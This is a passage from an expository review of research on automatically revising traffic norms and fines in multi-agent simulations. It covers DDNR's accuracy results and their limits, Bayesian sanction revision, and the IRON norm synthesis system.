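The table shows the average percentage of journeys of each kind.

| Rule | Good, allowed | Bad, allowed | Bad, forbidden | Good, forbidden | Accuracy |
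|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 44 | 4 | 3 | 54 |
| Weakened | 52 | 44 | 4 | 0 | 56 |
| Strengthened | 47 | 19 | 28 | 6 | 75 |
| Altered | 48 | 18 | 30 | 4 | 78 |

The original rules were mostly too weak. A quarter of the drivers ignored them, but only about 7% of journeys violated them. This was because some limits were too high for anyone to exceed, and others were so low that obedient drivers caused jams that kept those behind them from speeding. With so few violations, weakening the rules could correct little, and nearly all the improvement came from forbidding bad journeys that the original rules had allowed.

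Choosing candidates by accuracy was essential. When Dell'Anna and colleagues picked candidates at random instead, the new rules were 51% or 52% accurate, slightly less than the original rules.

DDNR also revised pairs of rules, one on speed and one on the distance to the vehicle ahead. It either revised each rule separately or chose the pair with the best combined score, which rewards a pair when both rules forbid a bad journey. By that standard, choosing the rules together worked better. Both rules were correct on 67% of journeys, compared with 63% when DDNR revised them separately and 46% for the original pairs.

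However, a driver who breaks one of two rules has already done something forbidden. If we count a journey as forbidden when it breaks at least one rule and allowed when it breaks neither, the order reverses, with pairs revised separately classifying about 80% of journeys correctly and pairs chosen together about 74%. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* uses this standard for sets of norms, and it seems more natural for traffic law.

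### Journeys the method had not seen

To check that the revised rules didn't just fit the journeys used to revise them, Dell'Anna and colleagues first held back a quarter of each data set. On the held-back journeys, the revised rules were 78% accurate and the original rules 53%. This shows that 1,125 journeys were enough to represent the other 375, which came from the same traffic under the same original rule.

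The second test used new journeys from a motorway with no rule in force. The altered rules' accuracy fell to 59%, while the original rules' accuracy was 50%. Dell'Anna and colleagues conclude that the altered rules partly overfit their data but still generalise better than the originals.

Even that may overstate the value of the altered rules, because a rule that forbids nothing would probably have done as well. The accuracy of such a rule is the share of journeys that are good. In the typical simulation, hardly anybody broke the original limit and about 62% of journeys were good, so traffic without a rule probably has a similar share. If so, the rule would have scored about 62% on the second test, slightly more than the altered rules.

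The paper also gives different figures for the size of the improvement. Its conclusion reports average gains of about 30% on the recorded journeys and 13% on unseen ones, and Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues repeat these figures in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Abstract)*. The detailed results for altered rules show gains of 24 percentage points on recorded journeys, and of 25 and 9 points in the two tests on unseen ones. The detailed results are the better ones to use because the paper shows how they were obtained.

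### When the rule caused the harm

DDNR treats the evaluator's labels as correct, but even an accurate label can mislead. A car that arrives late because it was stuck behind a truck is labelled bad for something the truck did. If the goal is to avoid traffic jams, a single journey can't meet or miss it, and the same behaviour may coincide with a jam on one day and not on another.

Dell'Anna and colleagues expect the selection step to cope with this kind of noise. If ten trucks make identical journeys and one of them coincides with a jam, a rule against that journey would be right once and wrong nine times, so the method would probably choose another rule. They leave testing the method on inconsistent labels to future work. Some errors also don't average out, and the argument doesn't cover those.

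The most serious such error occurs when the rule itself makes journeys bad. Suppose a limit holds every car to 60 km/h for the whole ten kilometres. The trip takes 600 seconds, so every obedient driver is late. These journeys are harmful and compliant, which DDNR counts as evidence that the rule is too weak. The authority should raise the limit, but lowering it to 50 km/h would forbid all these journeys and score close to 100% on the records, even though the trip would then take 720 seconds.

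Dell'Anna and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They write that if a very strict limit slows everybody down, the data can lead DDNR only to stricter rules, even though the designer may need a weaker one. They suggest recording journeys under several rules, and possibly under none.

Judging by the published figures, this seems to have happened in some of the simulations. Strengthening the rule brought no improvement in at least half of them, but it raised accuracy by 88 percentage points in the most successful one. A gain that large is possible only if at least 88% of the journeys were bad and went from allowed to forbidden. Since unregulated traffic appears to be mostly good, the original limit in that simulation had probably slowed everyone down. The new rule would then have been so accurate because it forbade the slow journeys that the old one had caused.

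Drivers also change how they drive in response to a new rule, whereas accuracy measures how well the rule sorts journeys made under the old one. Once the new rule is in force, three-quarters of the drivers will obey it, so different journeys will replace most of those it forbids. In the example with eight cars, the driver of car 6 might slow to 90 km/h in kilometre 8, or might wait until kilometre 9 and then do 120. We can't tell from the records which the driver would do, or whether the new journey would be good.

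None of the experiments put a revised rule into force and measured emissions and travel times again. The results therefore show that DDNR can find rules that describe past harm better, but not that those rules reduce harm. Running the same simulations under the new rules would have been the most useful test. Dell'Anna and colleagues plan to build DDNR into a system that monitors traffic continuously and revises its rules repeatedly, which would reveal a bad revision after it took effect.

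### Changing the fine instead

An authority can also keep the rule and change the penalty. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) gives the example of a ten-kilometre road with a limit of 15 km/h and a fine of €10,000. The system's goal is for no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but the trip takes 40 minutes at 15 km/h, so obeying the rule defeats the goal. The authority could raise the limit to 20 km/h, apply it only in heavy traffic, or end it halfway along the road. It could also keep the limit as it is and cut the fine to €5, so that more drivers break the rule and arrive on time.

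If the authority cut the fine instead of changing the rule, it would depend on drivers breaking a rule that it still announces, and the most obedient drivers would keep arriving late. A newcomer who saw drivers speeding and paying only €5 might also decide that the norm was barely in force.

In *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020) automate the choice of fines. Their example is a ring road where exceeding 50 km/h costs €100 and driving within two metres of the car ahead costs €20. The city wants cars to complete the loop quickly and few of them to stop. While the traffic runs, a Bayesian network (a model of how probabilities depend on each other) learns how often the city meets these goals when drivers obey each rule and when they break it. It keeps separate estimates for heavy and light traffic, and for a road with and without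 an obstacle.

A higher fine should help if the city meets its goals more often when drivers obey a rule, and a lower one should help if it meets them more often when drivers break it. The system decides how far to move the fine by estimating what different types of driver are willing to pay to drive as they like. In a traffic simulator, the method quickly found the best fines. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) tested an earlier version on one norm at a time. It settled on a fine faster than search methods that did not use such estimates.

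This approach requires some information about drivers' preferences, which DDNR does not require, but it can use drivers' responses to each new fine to correct mistakes. However, a fine affects only how many drivers follow the rule, so it cannot prevent harm caused by drivers who already follow it. On the simulated motorway, 44% of journeys were harmful but allowed and only 3% were harmless but forbidden, so even the best fine would have left most of the original rules' mistakes in place.

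### Rules that go into force at once

IRON, a 2013 system, starts with no rules and creates them while the agents are running. Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues tested it on a crowded simulated junction in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*. When two cars collide, IRON creates a rule for the situation a driver could see just before the collision, such as an obligation to stop when a car is approaching from the left. It announces the rule immediately and then keeps two scores for it.

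The first score, effectiveness, comes from the occasions when drivers obey the rule, and it falls when they collide anyway. The second, necessity, comes from the occasions when they break it. For the violations in one time step, the necessity score is

2 × harmful violations / (2 × harmful violations + harmless violations)

and IRON averages this with the earlier scores. If one violation in ten causes a collision, the score is 2/11, or 0.18. If two in ten do, it is 4/12, or 0.33. IRON drops a rule when either score stays below 0.2, after adding a margin for how much the score fluctuates. A rule that drivers can break almost without consequence therefore disappears. IRON also merges similar rules into a more general one if they all score well, and splits them again if the general rule does badly.

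In one typical run, drivers ignored the rules 30% of the time. IRON created its first rule after a collision at step 13 and its last at step 3,215. It tried 16 rules and ended with four, which prevented all collisions as long as drivers obeyed them. One of the four required drivers to stop behind a car heading the same way. It scored only 0.33 for necessity, because drivers usually broke it without colliding. Morales and colleagues call such a rule preventive and think drivers should follow it just in case. With a slightly higher threshold, IRON would have dropped the rule, and occasional collisions would have followed.

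IRON's rules prevented collisions as well as traffic lights did, but slowed traffic less. Crossing the grid took 27 steps under the rules and 46 with traffic lights, compared with 19 on an empty road.

IRON avoids DDNR's main weakness by evaluating each rule on what happens while the rule is in force. This works because a collision is easy to detect and results immediately from the drivers' actions. IRON looks back only one time step, so it could not link a speeding car to a delay five kilometres later. Its rules also apply to a single moment, with no equivalent of "until kilometre 7". When a collision involves several rules, IRON counts it against all of them because it cannot identify which one was responsible.

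Both systems leave the decision to a central program. *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues, 2023) presents a decentralised method in which the agents themselves direct the revision of explicit norms while the system runs.

IRON depends on violations more than DDNR does. It can measure whether a rule is necessary only when somebody breaks it. If every driver always obeyed, IRON would have no evidence that a rule was useless, and would keep it as long as obeying it caused no collisions. However, IRON settled on a stable set of rules in every run only when drivers broke the rules no more than half the time. Fewer runs settled at violation rates between 50% and 80%, and none did above 80%.
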